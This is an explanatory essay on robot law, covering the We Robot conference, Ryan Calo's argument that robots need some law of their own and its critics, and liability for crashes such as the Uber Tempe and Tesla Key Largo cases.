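# Robot law: Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and the We Robot conference

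## What is robot law, and how did We Robot bring its scholars together?

Robot law is a school of legal scholarship which holds that robots raise problems distinct enough to deserve their own study and some rules of their own. Most of its members are law professors, but engineers, philosophers and social scientists also contribute. They ask, for example, who should pay when a driverless car kills a cyclist, or what protects an owner when the police question a household robot. The school grew around We Robot, a conference that first met in Miami in 2012. Its main texts are Ryan Calo's article "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw" (2015) and two essay collections, both titled *Robot Law*, from 2016 and 2025.

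### What counts as a robot

There is no universally accepted definition of a robot. Scholars in this field usually start from an engineering definition, which Calo (2015) adapted for lawyers in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. It defines a robot as an artificial object or system that senses, processes and acts upon the world to at least some degree. A laptop with a camera is not a robot under this definition because it senses and processes but does not act on its surroundings. A remote-controlled car with a camera senses and acts, but it is not a robot either because the person holding the controller does the processing.

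Each element comes in degrees. Sphero, a programmable toy ball, registers little more than its own orientation, its distance from the player and whether someone is shaking it, while the PR2, a research robot, has dozens of sensors. NASA staff control much of what the Mars rover does, but the rover might not carry out a command that would take it over a cliff.

Acting is the hard element to define. A phone gives off light and sound, which are physical, so one could argue that it acts too. Calo's working answer is that a system acts only if it changes its environment directly, and that presenting information in readable form does not count. He then describes a case that is hard to classify under this rule, a room in which a projected figure walks about, talks with visitors through sensors and speakers, and can order takeaway food on credit. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that this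 system acts. Michael Froomkin, the law professor who hosted the first We Robot, used an even broader definition. In an interview with BRINK, which also ran as GE's *Robot Law* (2016), he counted a stock-trading program as a robot because it responds to stimuli in a way that affects the real world. By that definition a robot need not have a body, which makes it hard to distinguish robots from AI in general.

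The *Monthly Archives* (2012) of Froomkin's blog preserve the press release for the first meeting, which asked who is responsible when a robot learns to harm someone: the manufacturer, the programmers, the owner, or perhaps a neighbour who provoked it. Lawyers approach that with a few standard concepts:

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone else harm.
- Foreseeability is the requirement, in the law of civil wrongs (torts), that a defendant could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred.
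- Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of fault.
- Mens rea is the guilty state of mind that most crimes require.

### Cyberlaw and the law of the horse

Robot law scholars modelled their field on cyberlaw, the body of internet law and scholarship that took shape from the mid-1990s. An early problem in cyberlaw was jurisdiction, such as whether someone could sue a Californian company in Pennsylvania because people there could open its website. In a trademark case over the name Zippo, a federal court allowed such a suit because the company's site was interactive, and said that a site that only displayed information would not have been enough.

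Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, argued that a collection of such questions did not amount to a subject. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, was speaking at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, and his argument implied that this was not a field of its own. Many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them, get kicked by them and pay vets to treat them. A course that collected all these cases would be shallow, he said, because the principles that decide them belong to contract, property and tort. Even a student going into the horse trade would do better to take the general courses. He drew the same conclusion about intellectual property online. The law had not yet worked out how to treat the photocopier, so he thought it had little chance with a technology that was changing much faster. Scholars should first get intellectual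 property law right, he argued, and then apply it to networks.

Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers were competent to do anything more ambitious. He argued that their beliefs about computers were "highly likely to be false", and that combining two fields one knows little about gives the worst of both.

Lawrence Lessig, then a colleague of Easterbrook's, was in the room. Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that studying the internet shows how regulation works everywhere, whether or not the internet needs special rules. He argues that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he means the physical world as people find it or have built it. In his example of pornography, a child in a shop cannot easily hide being a child, so laws and norms against selling to children work fairly well. A website in 1999 had no automatic way to tell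 a child from an adult, so the same laws and norms were much less effective. Lessig calls the internet's software and hardware code. Code constrains people online as architecture does offline, and since people write it, governments can press them to write it differently. A lawyer who has learned this from the internet will also notice that a highway between two neighbourhoods regulates who mixes with whom. Lessig could therefore claim to pass Easterbrook's test for a specialised subject, that it should illuminate the entire law.

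I think Lessig's reply successfully defends studying the internet, but it doesn't settle whether any given technology needs its own law. Calo argued that robots do, because they can cause physical harm, they can behave in ways no one planned, and people tend to treat them as alive.

### Three internet lawyers

The founders of We Robot all worked on internet law before they turned to robots. A. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami had written about internet law, including encryption, since the mid-1990s. Ryan Calo, now at the University of Washington, worked on online privacy and by 2011 was also publishing on drones and open robotics. Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa had trained in both philosophy and law. According to the University of Ottawa's *Our community mourns passing Dr. Ian Kerr* (2019), he had worked on anonymity, electronic contracts and digital rights management, the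 software locks on copyrighted works. In 2004 he published a paper on software bots that get consumers to reveal information.

Froomkin wanted to start early because he regretted what had happened with the internet. He told BRINK's interviewer that engineers had already settled the internet's basic standards by the time he began writing about it. Their choices about privacy, security and domain names had legal consequences "that they could never have imagined". Robot standards were still open in 2012, so lawyers could hope to influence them. In the press release, he said he expected early design changes to avoid some problems and small changes in the law to deal with others. He expected the rest to be real conflicts between what robots might do and policies people value, and he wanted people to start discussing those early too.

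This plan needs engineers to take part, because they make the design changes. Their involvement also partly answers Easterbrook's worry about dilettantes. The journalist Wendy Grossman recalled in *Predatory inclusion*, her net.wars column on the 2025 meeting, that bringing the two professions together was still a novelty in 2012.

Sources differ on who founded the conference. The University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* page names only Froomkin, as does the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). But Froomkin wrote in *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019) that he, Calo and Kerr founded it together, and Grossman names the same three in net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). The joint founding is probably the better account, because Froomkin was in a position to know and his version shares the credit. Some sources may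 name only him because he chaired and hosted the first meeting.

### Discussants and human sensors

The first We Robot conference took place on 21 and 22 April 2012 at the University of Miami School of Law in Coral Gables, with free admission. The programme, We Robot (2012), was subtitled "Setting the Agenda" and opened with a paper by Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, on how to think about robots in law. Robot builders, including a company that makes ocean-going robots, also showed their work. Attendees spent one lunch break discussing whether and how the conference should continue.

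At We Robot, a discussant, rather than the authors, introduces and criticises each scholarly paper in at most ten minutes. The authors then reply in at most five, and everyone else talks for the rest of the session. Calo (2011), in *We Robot*, circulated these rules with the first call for papers. The format only works if people have read the paper beforehand. Froomkin, in the *Monthly Archives* (2016) of his blog, thought it made sessions much more substantive. net.wars noted in 2023 that the founders took part of the design from an existing conference of privacy law scholars.

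We Robot later added a day of workshops before the main conference, and engineers used it to correct lawyers' misconceptions about robots. Grossman described one session in net.wars' *Late, noisy, and wrong* (2018). Smart and his fellow engineer Cindy Grimm explained that a sensor measures only an electrical signal, from which everything else must be inferred. Smart had participants act out LIDAR, the laser ranging system on many self-driving cars. The device sends out a pulse of light and counts the oscillations of a crystal until the reflection returns, so it cannot measure any interval shorter than one oscillation. Smart and Grimm had built an art installation that used this kind of sensor to detect people's legs, and it failed in Portland because so many visitors wore black jeans.

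Jason Millar and AJung Moon ran a similar exercise in 2025. Six people played a single robot, one as its brain and five as its sensors, and tried to find a purple shirt. The sensors could report only what their fingertips could reach. Moon also described a student's robot that kept missing a croissant by 30 centimetres. Its sensor was slow, so the robot moved half a second too early, and adding a pause fixed the problem. Such details never reach policymakers, though an accident case could easily depend on one.

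The lawyers also ran exercises. We Robot's *#WeRobot Features Workshops Today* advertised a session for the 2021 workshop day in which mixed teams would draft legislation for robots, and warned that this can be as frustrating as getting code to work.

### From Miami to Berlin, and from robots to AI

For its first decade the conference moved mainly between Miami, Stanford, Yale and Seattle. Ottawa hosted a virtual meeting in 2020, Boston hosted in 2023 and Windsor, Ontario, in 2025. Miami's law school lists a "We Robot Europe" for 2024, but Grossman says the organisers skipped that year to return to their usual April date after the pandemic. The official numbering fits her account. The call for papers for Berlin, We Robot (2025), calls the April 2026 meeting the fourteenth, which is correct only if 2024 is not counted. Oxford will host the fifteenth on 23 and 24 April 2027, according to the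 Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

The conference's subject also changed. The call for the first meeting did not mention artificial intelligence, while the call for Berlin invited work on "robotics and artificial intelligence". The Miami programme and the Berlin programme, We Robot (2026), each list fifteen papers and presentations, so their titles are easy to compare.

| | Miami, 2012 | Berlin, 2026 |
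| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and presentations | 15 | 15 |
| Titles with a word beginning "robo-" | 11 | 5 |
| Titles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | 0 | 8 |
| Titles about war or weapons | 4 | 0 |

One Berlin title, on the EU's AI Act and robots for public safety, is counted in both middle rows. The Miami papers were mostly about physical machines, such as small drones, sex robots and autonomous weapons. Berlin had panels on accountability, on AI safety and audits, and on deepfakes, and Calo co-wrote a paper on negligence and AI agents.

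Titles are a crude measure, and part of the change is vocabulary. In 2012 Millar and Kerr wrote about "expert robots", which included systems giving medical advice that an author today would probably call AI. But people at the conference felt a real shift. Grossman wrote of the 2023 meeting that AI without a body seemed to have swallowed the robots, even after a visit to Boston Dynamics to watch a humanoid robot do gymnastics. Richards, Moon and Woodrow Hartzog, who all had work on the 2012 programme, were discussants in Berlin, so the shift was not a matter of new people replacing the old ones.

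### The two volumes of *Robot Law*

Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited the first *Robot Law* and launched it at the 2016 conference. It was not the first book on the subject. Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Robot Law*, a review of the volume, pointed to earlier ones by Ugo Pagallo in 2013 and by Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan in 2015. The contents list on Edward Elgar's *Robot Law* page has fourteen chapters in five parts:

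- Starting points (one chapter, by Richards and Smart)
- Responsibility (four chapters)
- Social and ethical meaning (four)
- Law enforcement (three)
- War (two)

The book came largely out of the first four conferences, according to a review excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*. Judging by their authors and subjects, nine of the fourteen chapters go back to the programme of the first conference, in 2012.

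Kerr died on 27 August 2019. Kristen Thomasen, who had spoken at the first We Robot on robots in interrogation and later chaired the Windsor meeting, joined Calo and Froomkin as the third editor of the second volume. Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen (2025), in *Robot law*, collected eleven chapters, mostly by We Robot contributors, and the contents list does not group them into parts. The subjects are:

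- robot rights and human welfare
- the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare
- how machines present themselves in everyday life
- unfair and deceptive robots
- "moral crumple zones", the subject of a paper Madeleine Clare Elish brought to We Robot in 2016
- foreseeability and the harm that platform algorithms do to marginalised communities
- medical AI that outperforms doctors
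- robot referees
- AI and authorship
- AI and the First Amendment
- drones and privacy, from a feminist perspective

This book has no chapter on war, which had its own part in 2016. Kerr is still a contributor. He wrote a chapter on medicine with Froomkin and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, and one on authorship with Carys Craig.

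## Do robots need law of their own?

Calo thinks they need some. He made the case in "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw", and his argument has four steps:

1. Every transformative technology has essential qualities, which set it apart from earlier technologies and from its own components. These qualities produce the legal problems that come with it.
2. Robotics has three of them: embodiment, emergence and social valence.
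3. They upset assumptions in many areas of law at once, including crime, tort, copyright, contract and the law of the sea.
4. Scholars should therefore study robotics as a subject of its own, and lawmakers should expect to change some of the law systematically.

Calo starts with the history of the internet, whose essential qualities he identifies as connection, collaboration and control. Connection led to disputes over jurisdiction, such as the Zippo case. Control, the power of a network's operator to watch and steer its users, led to disputes over privacy and over whether internet providers may slow some traffic. He expects robotics to raise different disputes because its essential qualities are different.

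He made modest assumptions about the technology. He expected robots to become cheaper and overcome known technical problems, and he left conscious machines out of his analysis. He doubted that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, but his argument does not depend on that forecast.

### Embodiment, emergence and social valence

Embodiment is the quality that lets software do physical harm. The economic loss rule, which bars most tort claims for purely financial losses, has long protected software makers. Few people would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects websites by stopping courts from treating them as the publishers of what their users post, so Facebook does not have to pay when one user defrauds another.

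Neither protection from liability fits robots well. The economic loss rule does not cover physical injury, and courts have let people sue when faulty software hurt them. Section 230 rests partly on free speech, which is hardly at stake when a machine breaks someone's arm. If an outside developer's app made a household robot hit a child, Congress would find it hard to protect the company that sold the robot the way it protects Facebook. But Calo thinks robotics needs outside developers as much as the internet did, so he expects lawmakers to face a dilemma.

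He concedes that tort law has long dealt with physical harm, but he thinks harm that depends on code is new. Code can have many authors, and nobody can test it completely. A small difference in software can make two physically identical robots behave very differently.

Emergence is useful behaviour that a machine's makers and users did not specify or predict. Calo prefers this word to "autonomy", which suggests that the robot has intentions. His legal example starts with an 1863 English case in which a barrel fell out of a warehouse window and hit someone. The victim did not have to prove what the owner had done wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". To use it, a victim must show that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the harm.

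Calo then replaces the barrel with a robot that jumps out of the window. The manufacturer and several programmers may each have some control over it, and perhaps nobody has exclusive control. In his more realistic version, several robotic systems help to diagnose and treat one hospital patient. Courts would have to decide whether to keep insisting on exclusive control. They may well cope, since in a 1944 case that Calo himself cites, a California court applied the rule for a patient injured while unconscious in surgery.

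Emergence can also cause trouble in software that has no body. The comedian Stephen Colbert set up a Twitter account that automatically put the names of Fox News personalities into film reviews. One tweet seemed to accuse a presenter of vomiting up a communion wafer. Anyone who knew the joke could see it was satire, but a similar program could publish something that would be defamatory if a person had written it. A court would then have to hold someone liable for words that nobody chose, or leave the victim with no remedy.

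Social valence is the tendency of people to respond to a robot as if it were a living agent. In one example Calo takes from P. W. Singer's book on military robots, a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot that had gone out of action. Calo expects similar behaviour in civilian life, where it would raise the question of whether injured rescuers can claim compensation. Someone who gets hurt saving another person can often claim against whoever caused the danger, because it is predictable that people will attempt a rescue. Courts do not extend this to people who rescue their possessions, since they regard risking one's life for an object as odd. Calo asks whether courts can still take that view once people's attachment to robots is deep and predictable.

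This example is weaker than the other two. The battlefield evidence consists of anecdotes and one study of bomb-disposal personnel, though people in laboratory experiments also attribute mental states to robots. Calo notes that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the effect is overrated. Pets are also a problem for the argument. People surely become as deeply and predictably attached to pets as to robots, yet a New York court refused to compensate someone who had rescued a cat from a roof.

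### Moderate legal exceptionalism

Even if robots raise all these puzzles, lawyers might solve them one at a time, so Calo needs a test for when a technology deserves separate legal treatment. The strongest internet exceptionalists, such as David Johnson and David Post, held that cyberspace was a separate sovereign that no existing state could govern. Easterbrook, in his "law of the horse" argument, saw no reason to treat it separately.

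Calo takes a position between them that he calls moderate legal exceptionalism. A technology is exceptional if bringing it into the mainstream requires systematic change to law or legal institutions, either to keep an existing balance of values or, if necessary, to replace it. One or two small adjustments are not enough, but the technology need not break the legal system or create entirely new doctrines. Railways are one of his candidates. Negligence existed before them, but they arguably made it spread quickly as a measure of liability.

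One of Calo's own examples shows a problem with the test. He imagines a fast-food chain automating so much work that most American states would have to re-examine their tax laws. He calls this a superficial change, even though he accepts that the law would have to change deeply. But a systematic tax reform to protect public revenue ought to meet the test as he words it.

He seems to be looking for something narrower, a technology that upsets an assumption on which several areas of law depend. That is also his best reason for studying robotics as one subject. Criminal law, defamation and tort all usually assume that someone intended the injury or could have foreseen it. If robots produce victims without perpetrators in all three, a solution in one should help in the others. Horse sales and horse kicks share no such assumption, so this reason also answers Easterbrook's objection.

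Calo sketches several systematic changes, including a new federal agency, but two follow most directly from emergence. The first is a lesser crime. Someone whose robot unexpectedly kills a passer-by may lack the mens rea for a serious crime. Legislatures could make it a misdemeanour to deploy a machine that is physically capable of a specific harm and then causes it. Calo compares this with existing offences such as obstruction. He thinks the new offence would publicly recognise the victim's injury and discourage people from using dangerous machines without good reason.

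The second change is in tort, where risk management could partly replace foreseeability. Calo expects some accidents to surprise everyone, especially when several systems interact. Early examples were the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and a book that rival pricing programs pushed to $23.6 million on Amazon. Strict liability alone would not solve the problem, because it still usually requires a plaintiff to show that the harm was foreseeable. Environmental and financial regulation offer another model, with default rules and liability rules that aim to keep the overall risk tolerable. Under such rules, it would matter less whether a defendant could have foreseen a particular accident.

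### Can tort law cope with surprise?

Two chapters of the 2016 *Robot Law* take opposite sides on whether robots need law of their own. In an early version of his chapter, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) argued that negligence and strict liability are probably insufficient for companies that sell or use autonomous robots. By "autonomous" he meant robots that work out their own problem-solving rules. He did not think the robots of the time, including armed drones, met that definition, so his argument was about future machines.

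Karnow's remedies are less radical than his diagnosis. According to Sousa e Silva, he suggested programming robots with common sense, meaning the general knowledge and intuitions that most people in a culture share, and with the ability to check and correct their own beliefs. He also expected people to get better at predicting robots as they spent more time with them. Both ideas would make robots more foreseeable, so courts could keep using the existing test, whereas Calo proposes relying on it less.

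F. Patrick Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, thinks existing American liability law can adapt to "sophisticated robots" without fundamental change. In a talk, Hubbard (2016) described these as large, mobile machines with growing autonomy, intelligence and connections to one another. According to Sousa e Silva, Hubbard considers the current system fair and efficient and believes it does not hold back innovation. Hubbard expects the main difficulty to be evidence, because it may be hard to reconstruct what happened when a learning robot interacts with other robots, people and animals. Robots could record the relevant data, with some loss of privacy. He also expects manufacturers to pay for more accidents as people do less of the driving and other dangerous work.

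Hubbard had brought an earlier version to the first We Robot, where Samir Chopra introduced it. Blackman's notes (2012), *Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury From "Sophisticated Robots"*, record some of the problems they discussed. It would be hard to divide fault among many component suppliers, and plaintiffs might ask legislatures to lighten their burden of proof. These are serious problems of proof, but they do not show that foreseeability has stopped working.

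Much of the disagreement depends on how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. The maker of a driverless car can easily predict that the car might hit a pedestrian, but not which odd combination of shadow, sensor and software will cause a crash. If courts require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, most road accidents will qualify. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a recent article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, takes this approach to AI agents that injure people. It rejects the defence that a harm was unforeseeable merely because the path to it was new, complex or obscure, because accepting that defence would put responsibility in the wrong place.

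Hubbard's argument is therefore more convincing for a single product with an obvious danger, such as a car. Calo's concern carries more weight when many systems from different makers interact and the kind of harm is unexpected. But there are fewer such cases than the phrase "unpredictable by design" suggests, and they probably don't justify moving all of tort law towards risk management.

### Balkin's reply

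Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, answered Calo within months in *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin 2015). He praised the article and expected much future research to start from it, but he rejected its first step. In his view, a technology has no essential qualities apart from how people use it, which keeps changing.

Balkin's simplest example is the mobile phone. In the mid-1980s people might have said that its essential feature was making calls away from home, but by 2015 this was a minor use of what had become a pocket computer. The internet changed as much. In 1991 people used it mostly for email and exchanging files. An observer might have thought its essential features were that it crossed borders, cost little and kept users anonymous. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had seemed. A few years later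 its most prominent feature was that strangers could easily use it to organise joint projects. Balkin thinks Calo could list the internet's qualities so neatly only because he was looking back over more than twenty years.

He makes a similar point about embodiment. Computers have always had bodies, and a laptop can break a toe if it falls on someone's foot. Robots differ because their programming lets them interact with their surroundings. Physical harm stands out to lawyers partly because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other harms from digital technology. If they had made software companies pay for lost data, a robot that injures someone would look much less like a new legal problem.

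Balkin also doubts that lawyers can keep robots apart from AI. A smart home controls the temperature, orders groceries and briefs its owner on the day, so its effects are physical, economic and social. Several of Calo's own examples of emergence, such as high-speed trading and automated speech, pose no risk of physical injury. People can also become attached to a talking program without a body. Balkin expected the boundary to blur further, and the We Robot programmes of 2012 and 2026 suggest he was right, at least for scholars.

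Balkin replaces the essential qualities with two problems. The first is how to allocate rights and responsibilities among people when a robot or AI agent does something useful or harmful. A victim might sue the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer, the maker of the operating system or any of the programmers. Outsiders may have added apps, and updates may arrive without the owner's knowledge. Each addition makes the system harder to predict and trace, and gives hackers another way in. Balkin expects people to be opportunistic, claiming credit when their robot invents something valuable and stressing how unpredictable it is when it destroys property. Liability without fault is the traditional way to prevent such excuses, but he warns that it may discourage innovation and may be inappropriate in criminal law, which counts against the lesser crime Calo suggests.

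The second problem is the substitution effect, Balkin's term for people letting robots and AI agents stand in for humans or animals, but only for some purposes. He compares it with a substitute teacher, who takes the class but may not get the regular teacher's pension. People rarely mistake a robot for a person, but they treat it as one when that suits them and as an object when it doesn't.

Substitution can be emotional, as when a soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, or calculated, as when a government sends robots to war because they have no families and don't come home in body bags. Lawmakers can also use it, for instance by pretending that a robot had a guilty mind so that they can apply existing rules on accomplices to its owner. Balkin adds that someone who deals with a robot is really dealing with the people who deployed it, often without realising it. Substitution covers much more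 than social valence, which describes how people react to robots but mostly leaves out who gains from the reaction.

Much of Calo's case holds up against this reply. Balkin agrees that emergence is a problem for existing doctrine, and he too prefers the word to "autonomy". He also endorses Calo's idea of a legal category halfway between person and object, though he thinks its position between the two will be unstable. Embodiment is still a useful description of how robots conflict with the liability rules of around 2015. But the claim that these qualities are "essential" does not hold up, nor does a firm boundary around robotics.

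The case for studying these problems together is stronger. It requires only that one technology upset the same assumption in several areas of law, which can be true for a time even if the technology has no fixed essence. But the assumption most at risk is that someone intended or foresaw the harm, and software without a body threatens it too. Calo's best argument therefore supports a field that covers both robots and AI.

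### Robots as separate bodies

In *The Robot and Human Futures*, Goding and Tranter (2023) go further than Balkin's critique, arguing that scholars of robot law have inherited their picture of robots from science fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, manufactured workers exterminate humanity, while in Isaac Asimov's stories built-in laws keep robots obedient. Both writers imagine robots as bodies separate from the humans they serve or replace. Goding and Tranter find the same view of robots in legal scholarship, along with constant anxiety about the human future. They cite Calo for defining a robot in the fullest sense as a physical object.

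Goding and Tranter think this picture misses how people live with digital technology. An automated car has a body, but it also sends data elsewhere and depends on what other systems do with it. People are not self-contained either. A delivery rider works as part of a combination of person, bicycle, phone and platform, and a driver may share the driving with the car. They add that the independent individual of legal theory was always a construct, and that it fitted privileged white men best.

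The criticism is partly unfair to Calo. He treated physical form as a matter of degree, was willing to count some virtual systems as robots, and proposed a category between person and object. Goding and Tranter also acknowledge a fair number of scholars who don't fit the pattern, and because they work from selected passages, they cannot show how common it is. Their point about separation is stronger, because Calo's examples usually have a robot on one side and a victim or owner on the other, which makes it easy to overlook cases where a person and a machine act together. But courts must still decide who pays after an accident, and Goding and Tranter offer little help with that, mainly calling for research into how law and technology already order the lives people share with machines.

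### Calo's position in 2025

Calo returned to these questions in *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025), a short book about how to analyse any technology from a legal point of view. He gives scholars four steps: define the technology, envision its effects on people, analyse what it means for the law, and choose an intervention. According to Wu (2026), in *Book review*, the first step still involves identifying a technology's essential and distinguishing attributes, so Calo has kept the concept that Balkin attacked.

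He now pairs it with warnings that Balkin would probably welcome. In the interview *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), Calo explained that policymakers tend to fixate on whichever version of a technology a company shows them. Nevada wrote its first driverless-car law around Google's car. The law covered any computer that did what a driver would normally do, so it also applied to luxury cars with self-parking or lane correction, and the state had to start again within a year. This is very close to Balkin's warning against treating one use of a technology as fixed and essential. Calo also defines technology by its effect on affordances, meaning what people are able to do, so human use is now part of his definition.

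In the interview, Calo said that if he embraces any exceptionalism about technology, it is "the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". He was comparing technology in general with other social facts, such as religion and race. Although the remark sounds like a retraction, it does not contradict his 2015 claim, in which he compared robotics with other technologies.

His view of what the law should aim for has widened. The 2015 test gave priority to keeping or rebalancing existing values. In the book, he asks scholars to state their normative baseline, which can be the situation before the technology arrived, an existing goal such as efficiency, or a new order. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, sees this as a way to direct technology towards public benefit as well as to restore what came before. The book's worked examples are augmented reality, machine learning and cochlear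 implants, so robots no longer have a special place.

Calo has also become less strict about the distinction between robots and AI. In *Law and Technology*, on the podcast Future Knowledge, he defined agentic AI by how it differs from "previous and constituent technologies", the same formula he had used for robots, and gave the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an early example. He thought negligence could be the right standard for such agents if developers can show that the agents benefit society and that there are workable standards of reasonable care, and that the case for strict liability is stronger if they can't. This view is more open to ordinary tort law than his 2015 suggestion that courts might need something other than foreseeability.

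Calo's reason for having a separate field has changed the most. In 2015 he argued from the qualities of robots. He later told Hendrix that technology now touches almost every area of law, so applying law to technology no longer distinguishes anyone, and that their method sets scholars of law and technology apart.

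## How should the law treat harm by robots and attachment to them?

In some of the best-known accidents with automated systems, a person shared control with the machine. Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the human in such cases, even one who had little control over what went wrong. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

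### Who takes the blame when control is shared

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

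Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make things worse. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off, along with the software that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died less than four and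 a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on Airbus, which already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Elish thinks certification contributes to this pattern. Regulators consider an autopilot to have worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. But researchers have known for decades that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency and that their skills fade when a machine does the work. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses.

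The concept explains public blame better than it helps a court decide whom to hold liable. Elish says she is writing about cultural perceptions, mainly American ones, and she gives a case that does not fit the concept. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

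### Tempe and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or predict her path. It eventually identified the need for an emergency stop. But Uber had turned off emergency braking while the computer was driving and had not designed the system to alert the operator, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). Uber turned off the braking to reduce erratic behaviour by the car, Fortune (2019) reported.

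Vasquez was looking down just before the crash. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at work messages. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted.

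Her case only partly fits Elish's description. Watching the road was her job, and she could control where she looked. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, named her inattention as the main cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had sent her out without a second employee. That is a fair point, because a company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours can predict that they will sometimes look away. Nobody was prosecuted for Uber's decision to send her out alone.

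Civil juries can divide the blame, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

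Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla blamed the crash on a distracted driver and said Autopilot had nothing to do with it. But Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. In her view, McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) also reported her concern that drivers might struggle to find the Autopilot warnings in the touchscreen manual.

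In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages for the two together. McGee had already settled. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when four business groups filed a brief on Tesla's side. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the plaintiffs wanted the car to have three more features:

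- a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. They also warn that such verdicts will make companies afraid to offer new safety technology. The point about the accelerator is serious because it casts doubt on whether a better Autopilot would have saved anyone. The warning about innovation is less convincing because Tesla could have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for without giving up the technology.

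The jury's division of fault helped these plaintiffs because they were bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Most American states award nothing to a plaintiff who bears most of the fault, so a driver in McGee's position who sued Tesla would usually have recovered nothing under the same 67–33 split. A driver can therefore still become the moral crumple zone even when a jury finds the manufacturer partly at fault.

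### When the machine is the better doctor

The loss of skill that Elish describes in pilots could also affect doctors. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau discuss this problem in "When AIs Outperform Doctors" (2019, reprinted in the second *Robot Law*) and argue that malpractice law, which is supposed to protect patients, could make diagnosis worse.

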